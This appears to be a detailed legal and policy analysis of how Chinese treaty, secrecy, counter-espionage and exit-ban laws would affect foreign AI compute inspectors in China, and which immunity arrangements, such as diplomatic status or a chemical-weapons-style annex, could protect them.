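The regulations' reference to measures by a "foreign state" would not reliably exempt international inspectors either, since the ministry applied the regulations to the EU, which is not a state.

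The Commission later approved JD.com's takeover of Ceconomy subject to commitments lasting ten years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU clears JD.com's takeover of German chain, flags subsidies as market risk*. JD.com must deal with Ceconomy on market terms, and an independent trustee will monitor compliance. It is unclear from public accounts whether JD.com ever supplied the information that the ministry had told it to withhold. JD.com might have received permission to supply it, or the Commission might have reached its decision without it.

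### When a treaty overrides Chinese law

China's constitution does not rank treaties against statutes, so the answer depends largely on the wording of each statute.

| Statute | What it provides for treaties |
|---|---|
| Civil Procedure Law | A treaty prevails where it differs from the law, except for any provision that China has not accepted |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Treaty terms can replace the usual conditions for sending personal information abroad |
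| Data Security Law | Authorities handle foreign requests under treaties, but companies still need approval |
| Export Control Law | Authorities can cooperate with other countries under treaties, but nobody may send abroad export control information that could endanger national security |
| Securities Law | The regulator can set up cooperation with foreign regulators; Article 177 has no treaty exception |
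| Law on Guarding State Secrets | No general treaty exception |

The Civil Procedure Law has the clearest treaty exception, but that law would rarely matter to an AI inspector. The State Secrets Law would matter far more, and it requires separate approval to disclose secrets to foreigners, so signing an agreement would not by itself give inspectors access to a classified log.

An agreement could have more legal force if it were ratified by the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the full congress's annual sessions. Under a 1990 law on concluding treaties, the Standing Committee must ratify political treaties, judicial assistance treaties, treaties whose parties have agreed on ratification, and treaties with provisions that differ from Chinese law. An agreement that gave inspectors a right to see records despite the secrecy and data laws would belong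 to the last group.

The negotiators could avoid ratification by promising access "in accordance with national law", because the agreement would then not conflict with Chinese law. But this would defeat the purpose, since inspectors would have no right under the agreement to anything that Chinese law forbids.

The Standing Committee adopted all the statutes in the table except the original Civil Procedure Law, which the full congress adopted. One can therefore reasonably argue that a treaty ratified by the Standing Committee has the same rank as these statutes, but that leaves it unclear which should prevail in a conflict. The Foreign Relations Law of 2023 requires China to carry out its treaties in good faith but also says that doing so must not harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest. An official could cite that limit to refuse an inspector.

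The safest method would be for the Standing Committee to ratify the agreement and also adopt a decision naming the statutes that inspections would override. It can suspend parts of a law for specified matters and a limited time, although this power is meant for domestic reforms. The committee normally meets every two months, so this need not take long if the leadership wanted it. China accepted chemical weapons inspections under a treaty that the Standing Committee had ratified.

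### What a ministry can promise

A memorandum signed by one ministry is quicker but much weaker. Under the 1990 law, a ministry can make agreements on matters within its own powers, but it needs a decision from the State Council if the matter is major or affects another ministry. An AI inspection would meet both conditions.

A ministry can change its own rules to fit a memorandum and commit to how it will use its approval powers. For example, the Ministry of Commerce could offer automatic export licences for inspections. It could not exempt a company from the Data Security Law, stop the Ministry of State Security from opening an investigation, or promise that a log would be declassified. The State Council could amend its own regulations, including those of April 2026, and order its ministries to cooperate, but it could not amend a statute.

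These limits matter less when a statute already lets the ministry approve requests. The 2022 agreement on US audit inspections was an arrangement between regulators, and Article 177 already allowed the Chinese securities regulator and other departments to consent. Article 36 of the Data Security Law could work in a similar way. It does not say that each request needs a separate approval, so the competent authority could perhaps approve a list of records for all inspections in advance.

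### Law or political will

How much these rules would matter after Beijing had signed an agreement is disputed. On one view, Chinese laws bind officials even when the leadership wants an inspection to succeed. An official who releases a classified file needs an approval that will still look valid years later, perhaps under different leaders, and a general statement of support from Beijing does not declassify the file. The 2026 regulations give this view some support, because a government that thought legal form did not matter would have had little reason to create a procedure for findings, announcements and applications for permission when it could have given companies instructions by telephone.

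The opposing view is that the laws would not block inspections once the leadership decided to allow them. The blocking rules mostly require approval from bodies that answer to the Communist Party leadership, and the State Secrets Law puts secrecy work under the Party's leadership. A Chinese court would be very unlikely to stop a ministry from approving an inspection that the leadership had agreed to. China has admitted American audit inspectors and foreign chemical and nuclear inspectors while keeping strict secrecy laws, and it suspended its rare earth export rules within weeks when a trade truce required it.

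The JD.com approval is weaker evidence for this. Global Times' *Chinese business group welcomes EU approval of Germany's Ceconomy acquisition* notes that it came during frequent trade talks between China and the EU, and that a Chinese business chamber credited dialogue for the result. But the EU made that decision, and no public evidence shows that China relaxed its order.

A more practical objection is that companies and local officials might stay cautious even if the leadership had decided to allow inspections. The manager of a data centre in Guizhou would gain almost nothing by showing an inspector an extra file, and could go to prison if someone later judged it secret. Chinese banks kept withholding loan files in the EU trade cases for more than a decade, even though their refusals led to findings against Chinese exporters. Most of the cost fell on the exporters, and the bankers would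 have been taking a risk by disclosing the files.

Nuctech behaved differently because it faced EU fines itself. By its own account, it handed over information even though it had an argument under Chinese law for refusing. So a company's caution seems to depend a great deal on which authority's penalties are most immediate. In an inspection inside China, nearly all of the most immediate penalties would be Chinese.

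Political will is the best guide to whether China would admit inspectors, but a much poorer guide to what they would see at a particular site, because the manager there would want written permission to rely on. The State Council could provide this by publishing an order that listed the records inspectors may see, named one authority to settle doubts and told officials not to penalise anyone who followed the order in good faith. The Standing Committee would still have to deal with the statutes, including the criminal penalties for giving state secrets to foreigners.

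## Espionage, detention and exit bans

Under the 2014 Counter-Espionage Law, the Ministry of State Security can investigate both those who requested records and those who handed them over, even if every record an inspector sees was lawfully released. A revision in force since July 2023 widened the definition of espionage and gave the ministry's officers more powers.

### What counts as espionage

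The National People's Congress' *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) lists several kinds of espionage in Article 4. Some require a link to a foreign intelligence service, such as accepting a task from one. The third item requires no such link and covers any overseas institution, organisation or individual that steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully provides protected material, and anyone in China who colludes with them.

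Before 2023, the Counter-Espionage Law protected state secrets and intelligence. The 2023 revision added any other "document, data, material or article related to national security or interests". Nobody has to classify such material in advance, so a chip inventory could qualify even if no secrecy official has seen it. Under Article 38, when officers suspect a crime, secrecy officials determine whether something is a state secret or intelligence. The article does not mention the added category, so state security officers alone may decide what falls within it.

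The addition probably increases the risk of investigation more than the risk of prison. Article 111 of the Criminal Law still covers only state secrets and intelligence, and before 2023 the courts already defined intelligence so broadly that most unpublished records in the new category could have led to a prosecution. But officers can now search, summon and fine people over material that may not meet the criminal definition. The new category is not limited to unpublished material, although "spying out" is a poor description of obtaining a public document such as a tender notice.

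Wu Yuliang (2022), the legislative committee head who presented the draft revision of the counter-espionage law to legislators, said the law was being revised partly because its definition of espionage was unclear. The new definition is longer but not much clearer, since it still ends with "other espionage activities".

### An inspector's ordinary work

A foreign or international inspector would normally be an "overseas individual" under Article 4. The inspector's work could then amount to espionage, depending on what the inspector does and what material is involved.

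The law has no exception for treaty inspections. In the Chinese text of Article 4, the word "unlawfully" applies only to providing material, so an engineer who hands over a log with valid approval does not provide it unlawfully. The inspector's protection is less direct, because the law covers "spying out" material without requiring that it be done unlawfully. However, the Chinese verb, 刺探, suggests prying into something others want to conceal, so it would be hard to apply to a written request that the Chinese government had agreed to receive.

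A compute log could relate to national security if, for example, it showed when a military customer used the chips. If the agreement listed compute logs among the records inspectors may request, asking for one should not count as "spying out." But if an inspector noticed a strange entry and casually asked a technician for the customer's contract, the approval might not cover the contract, and the request would look more like prying.

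A photograph of a rack of ordinary commercial servers has little to do with national security, but it could become a problem if it also showed an unreleased Chinese chip or a label naming a military customer. Approval to photograph the rack would not clearly cover either. An inspector would be safer if the host checked each picture before the inspector left the room.

If an inspector interviewed an engineer, the questions could count as spying out information and the answers as unlawfully providing it. Paying the engineer would add buying. Article 4 also covers inducing a state functionary to turn against China. That would not apply to an ordinary employee of a private company, but it might be used against an inspector who encouraged an official to reveal a hidden training run. Approval for a supervised interview would remove most of this risk, but it would not protect a confidential whistleblower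 channel unless both the agreement and Chinese law provided for one.

Inspectors who bring measuring equipment into China could breach its Counter-Espionage Law. Article 15 forbids people to unlawfully possess or use specialised espionage equipment, and the Ministry of State Security decides what counts. State Council rules from 2017 include in this category electronic monitoring and interception devices used to obtain intelligence. A network tap, which intercepts traffic between chips, comes close to this description. The ministry could remove the risk by approving each device in writing before it arrived. Without that approval, officers could confiscate the device and detain the inspector for up to ten days, even if the inspector had committed no crime.

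Approval to inspect would not excuse an inspector who was also carrying out a task for an intelligence agency. Chinese investigators might suspect any American team of doing this, since a government that receives inspection findings will naturally compare them with its own intelligence. An international inspectorate that chose its own questions would be easier to defend against that suspicion.

### Searches of people and devices

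During counter-espionage work, officers can check a foreigner's identity papers and ask questions, and can search the belongings of anyone they suspect or cannot identify. With approval from the head of a state security office at city level or above, they can also examine the electronic devices of "relevant" individuals and organisations, who need not be suspects. With the same level of approval, officers investigating espionage can search people and premises and seize property. The law requires at least two officers for these measures, and a video recording of important searches and seizures.

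The ministry issued more detailed procedures in April 2024, which have been in force since that July. CISTEC (2024), a Japanese organisation that advises companies on export controls, translated the main articles. Officers normally need a written notice to inspect a device. In an emergency they can show their identity cards instead, but they still need approval. The person under inspection or a witness must be present. If officers cannot inspect the device on the spot, they can have the owner bring it to a place they choose, or take it there themselves if the owner consents.

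Consent matters much less once officers suspect a violation, because they can then seize the device. When they collect electronic evidence from suspicious items, they must keep the original storage medium if possible. An inspectorate that loses one laptop could lose its findings from several sites and its list of sites to visit next.

CISTEC quotes a legal scholar who told Radio Free Asia, which the US government funds, that the rules let officers search people's devices without a warrant or a criminal investigation. The ministry replied in May 2024 that it was absurd to claim that everyone entering China would have their phone checked. It said officers could examine devices only for counter-espionage work, for example when someone secretly photographs a military zone. It also complained that some Western countries search travellers' phones at the border, and American border officers can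 indeed do so without a warrant.

But the ministry's assurance was about ordinary travellers. An AI inspector who collects technical data for a foreign body is much closer to the people the rules are meant for.

State Council Decree 841 took effect in September 2026. It also allows border officials to require travellers to provide documents and electronic data to verify who they are and why they are travelling, according to Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), a translation of the decree's first seven articles. A foreigner who makes false statements in a visa application can be barred from entry for one to five years, and whoever writes the invitation letter is responsible for its accuracy. An inspector's visa papers should therefore describe the inspection plainly, and a Chinese company might hesitate to sign an invitation letter that does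 so.

### Detention before charge

State security officers can summon someone suspected of breaking the Counter-Espionage Law and question them for up to eight hours. The limit is 24 hours if the case is complex and the person may face detention or is suspected of a crime. Officers may not issue consecutive summonses. They must tell the person's family the reasons for the summons, but can delay this if it might hinder the investigation.

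Espionage that does not amount to a crime can bring up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, or a larger fine if the person profited by more than that. According to the National People's Congress text, the state security office imposes these penalties itself. The detainee can ask for a review within 60 days and then go to court, but the detention would normally be over by then.

If officers suspect a crime, they can use the much stronger powers in the Criminal Procedure Law. The harshest is "residential surveillance at a designated location", which allows up to six months' custody before formal arrest. According to ISHR, a human rights organisation in Geneva, the police choose the building and need not disclose where it is. Zhou (2021), in *Residential Surveillance at a Designated Residence*, argues that the provisions tacitly allow the police to deny suspects contact with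 relatives and lawyers for the whole six months. The police can use this measure on suspects who have no fixed residence and on those in major national security cases, so an inspector staying in a hotel could qualify on both grounds.

Caixin (2024) reported that Chinese legal scholars also wanted to abolish the measure because some officers had used it to torture suspects into confessing. In March 2026 the legislature approved a plan to amend the Criminal Procedure Law, partly to deal with controversial detention practices, according to Caixin's *China Plans Major Criminal Procedure Law Overhaul* (2026).

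Espionage suspects may benefit least from any reform. Bitter Winter, a magazine that campaigns for religious freedom, describes new rules that add procedures and oversight to designated-location surveillance but emphasise its use in national security cases.

### Expulsion and exit bans

The Chinese authorities could respond to the same conduct by making an inspector leave or stopping them from leaving. Under Article 66 of the Counter-Espionage Law, the Ministry of State Security can order a foreigner who has broken the law to leave by a deadline, and decide when they may return. If it deports them, they cannot come back for ten years. The ministry's decision is final. It can also refuse entry to a foreigner who "may" endanger national security after arriving, so it could reject an inspector who had done nothing wrong.

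An exit ban is an official order that stops a person from leaving China. Several laws provide for one, each with its own grounds:

| Ground | Who can be stopped | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect or defendant in a criminal case | Chinese citizens and foreigners | The authorities handling the case |
| Unresolved civil case | Chinese citizens and foreigners | A court |
| Suspected espionage | Chinese citizens and foreigners | A state security office at provincial level or above |
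| Possible harm to national security after leaving | Chinese citizens | The Ministry of State Security or another central department |
| Breach of export control or technology trade rules that may endanger industrial or technological security | Chinese citizens | The Ministry of Commerce or another central department |

None of these grounds requires a criminal conviction, and a suspect can be barred from leaving China before being charged. Under the civil ground, a data centre operator that claimed an inspector's equipment had damaged its servers could sue the inspector and ask the court for an exit ban.

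The last ground in the table comes from Decree 841. The decree sets time limits of six months to three years for some other exit bans, but none for this one. Officials must normally tell the person the reasons for a ban and how to challenge it. They can withhold this notice if it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, so the person may learn of the ban only at the airport.

Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) argues that the decree violates the right to leave a country because its grounds are vague and its restrictions need not be proportionate. That criticism seems justified, at least for bans without notice. The organisation also reads Article 5 as allowing exit bans on foreigners on China's sanctions lists. But the article refers to refusing them travel documents and entry, and Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, also describes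 it as a ban on entry. The article also mentions "relevant measures", but only where they are lawfully required, so an exit ban would still need a basis in another law.

### Cases since 2023

The best-known recent espionage case involving a company employee began in March 2023, when Chinese authorities detained a Japanese executive of the drug company Astellas. They formally arrested him that October, and in July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage. The authorities have not published the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge whether his conduct resembled an inspector's work.

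The raids on consultancies are more informative because those companies' business was gathering information. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates companies for clients, and detained five Chinese employees. Beijing's statistics bureau later fined the firm about US$1.5 million for conducting surveys for foreign clients without approval. Mintz said in March 2025 that all five employees had been released. An inspectorate that sent the same questionnaire to many Chinese companies would need to make sure the survey rules did not apply to it.

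In May 2023 Chinese state television showed raids on Capvision, which arranges paid interviews between clients and industry specialists. The broadcaster accused the consulting industry of helping foreign clients obtain secrets, and Capvision promised to comply with national security rules. AI inspectors would also interview specialists, but under an agreement with the Chinese government, which Capvision's clients did not have.

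Exit bans have affected people with no public link to espionage. In July 2025 China stopped Chenyue Mao, a Wells Fargo banker, from leaving. The foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal case. Human Rights Watch reports that neither Mao nor a US federal employee barred from leaving that month had been charged.

The closest case to AI is that of Manus. In March 2026, the authorities stopped the company's co-founders from leaving China, and in April China prohibited its sale to Meta. CISTEC (2026) notes that Decree 841, which came later, gives such exit bans a clear legal basis.

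#### How common are these cases?

There is no complete public count of detentions or exit bans. The available figures measure different things:

- Chinascope's *China Intensifies Anti-Espionage Measures with New Regulations and Nationwide Efforts* counts at least 17 Japanese citizens detained since 2014, five of whom were still in custody in mid-2024. It covers one nationality, and unpublicised cases may be missing.
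- Nicholas Burns, then the US ambassador, said in early 2024 that China had raided "six or seven" American businesses since the previous March, according to The Cipher Brief. This was a spoken estimate of companies, not people.
- The American academics Chris Carr and Jack Wroldsen found 128 cases of foreigners barred from leaving between 1995 and 2019. They could find only cases that had become public, and their count ends before the recent laws.

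About 100,000 Japanese citizens lived in China in 2023, so 17 known detentions in roughly a decade suggest a very low risk for an ordinary resident. An inspector's risk could be much higher, because few residents have jobs that involve regularly asking about advanced chips. It could also be lower, because detaining an invited inspector would damage an agreement Beijing had chosen to sign. The risk would probably rise sharply if relations worsened or if an inspector found something embarrassing.

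Even a low risk of detention or an exit ban could make it difficult to recruit inspectors. In early September 2026 the US State Department updated its travel advice to warn Americans of arbitrary law enforcement and exit bans in China, according to Chiang Rai Times' *China Tightens Travel Rules* (2026). The US government would have to explain why its inspectors should go despite this warning.

### The government's explanation

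The Chinese government presents these measures as a response to a real threat and as limits on its own officers. Wu told legislators that spies were using more hidden methods and pursuing a wider range of targets. The Ministry of State Security describes its 2024 procedures as part of governing the country according to law (Global Times, *China's Ministry of State Security releases documents on administrative law enforcement procedures*, 2024). The Counter-Espionage Law requires officers to keep trade secrets confidential and makes them liable for torture and unlawful detention.

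In January 2024 the ministry published a list of ten situations that can lead to questioning, according to Firstpost's *Beijing's intelligence agency reveals 10 conditions of starting a national security probe* (2024). The list gives people some warning, but a company cannot use it to determine whether a particular chip count relates to national security.

Officials have said that the technology provision in Decree 841 is meant to combat illegal transfers abroad. Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026), by a Chinese law firm, argues that the decree does not aim to restrict movement in general. It points out that the provision requires an actual violation, so nobody can lawfully be stopped merely for working for an AI company. However, a person who is given no reasons for a ban will find it hard to show that there was no violation.

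In November 2023 Xi Jinping also tried to reassure foreign companies, telling American business leaders that China's doors were "wide open" and promising "heart-warming" measures to make it easier for foreigners to do business there. Burns complained a few months later that the raids contradicted this message. Neither of Xi's promises limits what the Ministry of State Security may investigate, so inspectors would need a more specific commitment, preferably signed by the ministry itself.

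### Chinese engineers, interpreters and escorts

The Chinese people who help an inspector would be in more danger than the inspector. A foreigner who gets into trouble may just be sent home and has a government to argue for their release, while a Chinese engineer has neither protection.

A case published by the Ministry of State Security in April 2024 shows that the danger can begin with an ordinary question. According to CISTEC's translation (2025), an employee in the Shanghai office of a foreign metals company asked a deputy manager at a Chinese rare earth company which bidder had won a tender. The manager did not refuse, and the employee, on a foreign colleague's instructions, then offered him money for details of China's purchases and stockpiles. The authorities took compulsory measures against those involved.

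The Shanghai employee's case involved payments and secret material, which makes it much more serious than an authorised interview. But an inspector's locally hired assistant could end up in a similar position if a foreign superior told them to seek information that the company had not been cleared to share.

An engineer who explained a controlled training method without a licence could face an exit ban under Decree 841, in addition to any other penalty. National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* warns that Chinese engineers and researchers may receive no advance notice, and that the government had not published guidance on how it would apply the provision. The Ministry of State Security can also stop citizens from leaving because of harm they may cause later, even if they have broken no rule. The risk of a ban would give AI researchers who expect to attend conferences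 abroad a good reason to say little to inspectors.

An interpreter can be at risk without handling any records, because anyone who knowingly provides labour, information, premises or other help to a person engaged in espionage can receive the same 15 days' detention and fine as the spy. The word "knowingly" should protect an interpreter who translates an approved list of questions, but it offers less protection to one who has read the list and translates an inspector's unapproved question. Inspectors could avoid putting local interpreters in this position by bringing their own.

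A government escort with written orders would be safer than a company employee. But escorts, interpreters and engineers would all have to report any espionage they discovered and answer truthfully if state security officers questioned them about it. If they refused to give evidence about someone they knew was committing criminal espionage, they could be detained for up to ten days or prosecuted. So an inspector could not promise that an interview would stay confidential, even if everyone in the room wanted it to.

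The company has its own reasons to discourage help. It must take precautions against espionage and train its staff to do the same. If officers decided it had assisted a spy, they could fine it up to 500,000 yuan, or more if it had made a larger profit. They could also advise its regulator to suspend its business or revoke its licence.

The Counter-Espionage Law protects people who help state security officers and forbids retaliation against them. It has no similar protection for people who help foreign inspectors. An agreement could require China to create one, but outsiders would struggle to enforce it. If an engineer lost a promotion or a passport a year after an inspection, the inspectorate might never find out, and even if it did, it would have difficulty proving why it happened.

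## Which inspectors would have immunity?

The Ministry of State Security can search most foreigners in China, detain them or stop them from leaving, but some visitors have immunity under treaties that China has joined. An AI inspector's immunity would depend mainly on the inspector's legal status.

### Inviolability and immunity

Inviolability protects a person, papers or equipment from arrest, search or seizure by the host state. Immunity from prosecution stops the host's courts from trying someone for any crime, even one unrelated to the job. Immunity for official acts covers only what the person did as part of the job.

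Suppose Chinese police suspected an inspector of stealing a company's files. They could not arrest the inspector or search the inspector's laptop if the inspector's person, papers and property were inviolable. But if the inspector had immunity only for official acts, the police could arrest the inspector and argue that theft was not part of the inspection. The inspector might win that argument, but only after months in custody.

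The main treaty is the *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (1961). It requires people with immunity to obey the host country's laws, so immunity prevents punishment for breaking those laws but doesn't make it legal to break them. The diplomat's government can waive the immunity, but must do so expressly.

China is a party to the convention, with reservations only to Articles 14 and 16, according to an edition published by Hong Kong's Chief Secretary for Administration's Office. Those articles concern the ranking of ambassadors and do not affect immunity.

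China's *Regulations Concerning Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities* (1986) repeat most of the convention's protections. Any treaty that provides otherwise overrides them, unless China has made a reservation to that provision. An immunity clause in an AI treaty would therefore have a clearer basis in Chinese law than a clause giving inspectors access to classified records, because the State Secrets Law has no general treaty exception.

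### Six possible statuses

| Status | Main source | Protection from arrest and prosecution | Notes and devices | Lodging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accredited diplomat | Vienna Convention and 1986 regulations | Full | Protected, but officials can sometimes open baggage | Protected |
| Official of a UN body | UN privileges conventions | For most officials, only immunity for official acts | Protected if they belong to the organisation | No specific protection |
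| Expert on a UN mission | 1946 UN privileges convention | No arrest or detention; immunity for official acts | Papers protected; no seizure of baggage | No specific protection |
| Inspector named under a treaty | The treaty, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention | Full, on the chemical weapons model | Protected, including samples and approved equipment | Protected |
| Government employee on an ordinary visa | No treaty | None that an inspector could rely on | None | None |
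| Contractor | No treaty, unless the agreement covers contractors | None | None | None |

After the mission ends, anyone in the first four rows would normally keep immunity for official acts but lose the other protections.

#### Diplomats

Sending inspectors as embassy staff would give them strong protection without a new treaty. They would not all need diplomatic rank, because an embassy's technical staff also have full protection from arrest and prosecution unless they are Chinese citizens or permanent residents of China.

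The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations was designed for embassies. It lets diplomats find out about conditions in the host country only by "lawful means", and it gives them no right to enter a company's machine room. The host can limit the size of an embassy and refuse officials of a particular category, so China could lawfully refuse AI inspectors as embassy staff.

Inspectors could also have trouble taking notes home. Officials can open a diplomat's personal baggage, with the diplomat or a representative present, if they have serious grounds to think it contains something that may not lawfully leave China. A notebook of controlled technical details might qualify. The embassy could send the notes in its diplomatic bag, which China may not open. But unless the agreement allowed this, China would probably see it as evading its secrecy and export rules.

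#### UN officials and experts

Under the 1986 regulations, the immunity of visiting UN officials and experts depends on the international conventions China has joined. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives most UN officials immunity for official acts but no general protection from arrest. Outside experts on temporary missions are protected from arrest, and the host may not seize their baggage. A 1947 convention covers officials of the UN's specialised agencies, such as the World Health Organization. An AI inspectorate outside the UN system would need its own agreement with China.

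Immunity for official acts does not settle who decides whether an act was official. In a 1999 opinion about a UN expert, the International Court of Justice wrote that national courts should set aside the Secretary-General's view only for the most compelling reasons. The 1946 convention lets the International Court settle disputes, but China made a reservation to that provision. If a Chinese court ruled that an expert's question to an engineer was spying, the UN could protest but probably could not take China to court.

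#### Visiting officials and contractors

A visiting official's immunity could depend heavily on the type of visa. Under Article 22 of the 1986 regulations, a foreign official who enters on a Chinese diplomatic visa has the immunity and inviolability "necessary" for the stay. A diplomatic passport without that visa is enough only if China and the issuing country have waived visas for each other's diplomatic passport holders. The regulations do not define "necessary", so the official might not know in advance whether the protection covers a laptop.

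An official on an ordinary visa has no such protection. Customary international law gives state officials some immunity for official acts, but it is doubtful that this covers espionage in the host country. A contractor who came to repair a camera or a network tap would be no better protected.

Article 22 also lets the Chinese government extend the same protection to any other visiting foreigner. China could use this for a trial inspection, without new legislation, by confirming in writing that the whole team, including contractors, was covered. The confirmation should list the protected devices and papers, since the article does not.

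### The chemical weapons model

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the fullest set of protections for inspectors that an AI agreement could copy. They are in Part II of its Verification Annex, and China has accepted them as a party to the convention.

#### Naming inspectors in advance

Only inspectors and inspection assistants on an agreed list may take part. The Technical Secretariat, which runs the inspections, sends each state their names, nationalities, ranks and qualifications. The state has 30 days after acknowledging the list to reject anyone in writing, and need not give a reason. Anyone it has not rejected by then counts as accepted.

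A state can also object later to an inspector it has accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the state is notified of an inspection, it may not remove anyone from that inspection team. If rejections leave too few inspectors, the head of the Secretariat can take the matter to the convention's Executive Council.

Naming inspectors in advance would suit AI inspections well. China could check them for links to intelligence agencies before they arrived, and inspectors would know China had accepted them by name. But China could also reject the people who knew most about its chips, so an agreement would need a limit on rejections or a body to handle excessive ones.

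The Annex also requires states to issue multiple-entry visas, valid for at least two years, within the same 30 days. An AI agreement with this rule should specify what inspectors must write on the visa form, because an omission can itself lead to an exit ban.

#### What the Annex protects

From arrival to departure, inspectors have the same inviolability as diplomats. They cannot be arrested or prosecuted, and they have nearly complete immunity from civil suits. A data centre operator therefore could not get an exit ban on an inspector by suing over damaged servers, so the agreement would need to give the operator another way to seek compensation.

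The team's living quarters, offices, papers and records are also inviolable. Inspectors can communicate with their headquarters in code, and countries they pass through must protect them and their records too. They keep immunity for their official acts after they leave.

The Annex explicitly protects samples and approved equipment. In an AI inspection, a sample might be a chip removed for testing or an extract from a compute log. The host can check equipment at the point of entry, with the team present, and exclude anything that does not match the approved description or lacks the right documents. It would be hard to call a network tap unlawful spying equipment after it had passed this check.

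The Annex gives less protection to observers, who accompany the international team on behalf of the state that demanded the inspection. They have the inspectors' privileges except those for samples and equipment, so an American observer would be safe from arrest, but the observer's measuring device could be open to seizure.

#### Abuse and waiver

If the host thinks an inspector has abused these privileges, it must consult the Director-General, who heads the Secretariat. Together they decide whether there was an abuse and, if so, how to prevent another. The Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity if the immunity would impede justice and waiving it would not harm the convention's work. The waiver must be express, as it must be when a government waives a diplomat's immunity.

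This arrangement depends on both sides trusting whoever decides whether to waive immunity. The head of an international body might plausibly waive it for an inspector caught selling model weights. If the inspectors were American officials under a bilateral treaty, Washington would presumably decide, and Beijing would have less reason to expect a fair decision. The United States and the Soviet Union nevertheless gave each other's inspectors similar protections in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, so an international body is not essential.

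### How well immunity has worked in China

#### The Japanese diplomat, 2022

On 21 February 2022, Chinese authorities detained a Japanese embassy diplomat at a Beijing hotel. He was having lunch with a Chinese citizen, and they held him for several hours without letting him call the embassy, according to Tokyo Review's *A Japanese Diplomat Detained in Beijing* (2022).

Japan said he had been doing legitimate work. At an *Extraordinary Press Conference* (2022) the next day, Foreign Minister Yoshimasa Hayashi called the detention "a clear violation" of the Vienna Convention and said Japan had demanded an apology. Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Hua Chunying replied at a *Regular Press Conference* (2022) that the diplomat had engaged in activities "inconsistent with the individual's capacity". When a reporter asked what these were, she told him to ask the Japanese embassy.

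The convention's text favours Japan, because Article 29 forbids "any form of arrest or detention" and has no exception for spying. Global Times quoted Li Baiyang, an intelligence expert at Wuhan University, as saying this protection is not absolute. The newspaper added that Chinese foreign ministry protocols allow temporary detention on the spot if a diplomat's espionage or violence could cause further damage.

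The International Court of Justice gave some support to a narrow exception in its 1980 judgment on the American hostages in Tehran. It accepted that police may briefly arrest a diplomat caught committing an offence, to prevent that particular crime. This might justify interrupting the handover of a document, but hours of questioning would be much harder to justify.

China rejected Japan's protest but released the diplomat the same day. The Astellas executive detained in Beijing the following year had no diplomatic immunity and went to prison. The comparison is imperfect because the conduct in the two cases may have been very different, but it suggests that even disputed immunity gives substantial protection.

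An inspector could face the same dispute. If an inspector met an engineer for lunch without telling the host, China could say that the lunch was not part of an inspection. Full inviolability should still prevent an arrest, but the inspector would be safer keeping to meetings that the agreement clearly allowed.

#### The Canadian diplomat on leave, 2018

Michael Kovrig had served at the Canadian embassy in Beijing, but he was on unpaid leave and working for the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, when Chinese authorities detained him in December 2018. Nine days earlier, Canada had arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese technology company Huawei, at the request of the United States.

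Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, accused China of failing to respect Kovrig's diplomatic immunity. China answered that Kovrig was no longer working as a diplomat and had entered on an ordinary passport and a business visa. China had the better argument about his status at the time, because diplomats normally lose full immunity when they leave the country after their posting.

Under Article 39 of the Vienna Convention, Kovrig kept his immunity for what he had done as a diplomat in Beijing, so China could not prosecute him for that work. But he had lost his inviolability, so China could detain him on another ground and still question him about it. Canadian officials objected that his interrogators had asked about his diplomatic work. A Chinese court tried him for espionage in March 2021, and he left China that September, on the day Meng was allowed to leave Canada.

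Former AI inspectors would run a similar risk if they returned to China as tourists or consultants. They would still have immunity for their inspections, but the police could detain them for something else and then question them about what they remembered of Chinese data centres. An agreement could reduce this risk by forbidding either government from questioning former inspectors about their work.

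#### The US Commerce Department employee, 2025

In April 2025, a naturalised American who worked for the Patent and Trademark Office, part of the US Commerce Department, flew to Chengdu to visit family. State security officers took his passport, credit card and devices and questioned him about his earlier army service maintaining Black Hawk helicopters, according to TRT World's *Exit bans, corporate curbs, and espionage fears*, which draws on The New York Times. They later returned the passport but would not let him leave China.

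The State Department said the US government employee barred from leaving China had travelled "in a personal capacity", according to Bloomberg Law's *State Department Confirms China Kept US Citizen From Leaving* (2025). He therefore had no evident claim to diplomatic immunity. China reportedly imposed the exit ban because he had not disclosed his government job on his visa application. A source told the South China Morning Post that the ban related to actions Beijing considered harmful to national security.

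Washington sent Beijing a very high-level message asking that he be allowed to leave, according to the Taipei Times (2025), citing The Washington Post. It is unclear from public accounts whether he has since gone home. By mid-September, China had lifted the exit ban it placed on the Wells Fargo banker that summer, ahead of a possible meeting between Trump and Xi, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Lifts Wells Fargo Banker's Exit Ban in US Trade Talks* (2025).

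Working for the US government did not protect this Commerce Department employee, and apparently made Chinese officers more suspicious of him. Some of the department's export control staff would be obvious candidates for an inspection team. They would need diplomatic visas or places on a treaty list, and would be unwise to stay on for family visits after the mission ended.

### What immunity would not cover

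#### Expulsion and surveillance

Under the Vienna Convention, China can declare a diplomat unwelcome at any time, without explanation and even before the diplomat arrives. An inspector on the embassy's staff who found something embarrassing might have to leave within days. The Verification Annex protects inspectors better because a state cannot remove members of a team once it knows an inspection is coming. But neither treaty could physically stop a government from expelling inspectors, and an AI agreement would need to treat expulsion as a breach.

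Surveillance is harder to prevent because the inspectors may never find out about it. Inviolability covers electronic documents, according to *Diplomatic and consular law*, a legal guide from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The guide also says that states often break this rule by hacking. China could also follow inspectors in the street or film them in a data centre without arresting anyone or opening a file. Inspectors should assume that China can learn which records interest them, and they should keep the list of future sites at headquarters.

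#### Chinese team members and local staff

Diplomats who are Chinese citizens or permanent residents of China have inviolability and immunity only for official acts. A foreign embassy also needs China's consent to appoint a Chinese citizen as a diplomat, and China can withdraw that consent at any time.

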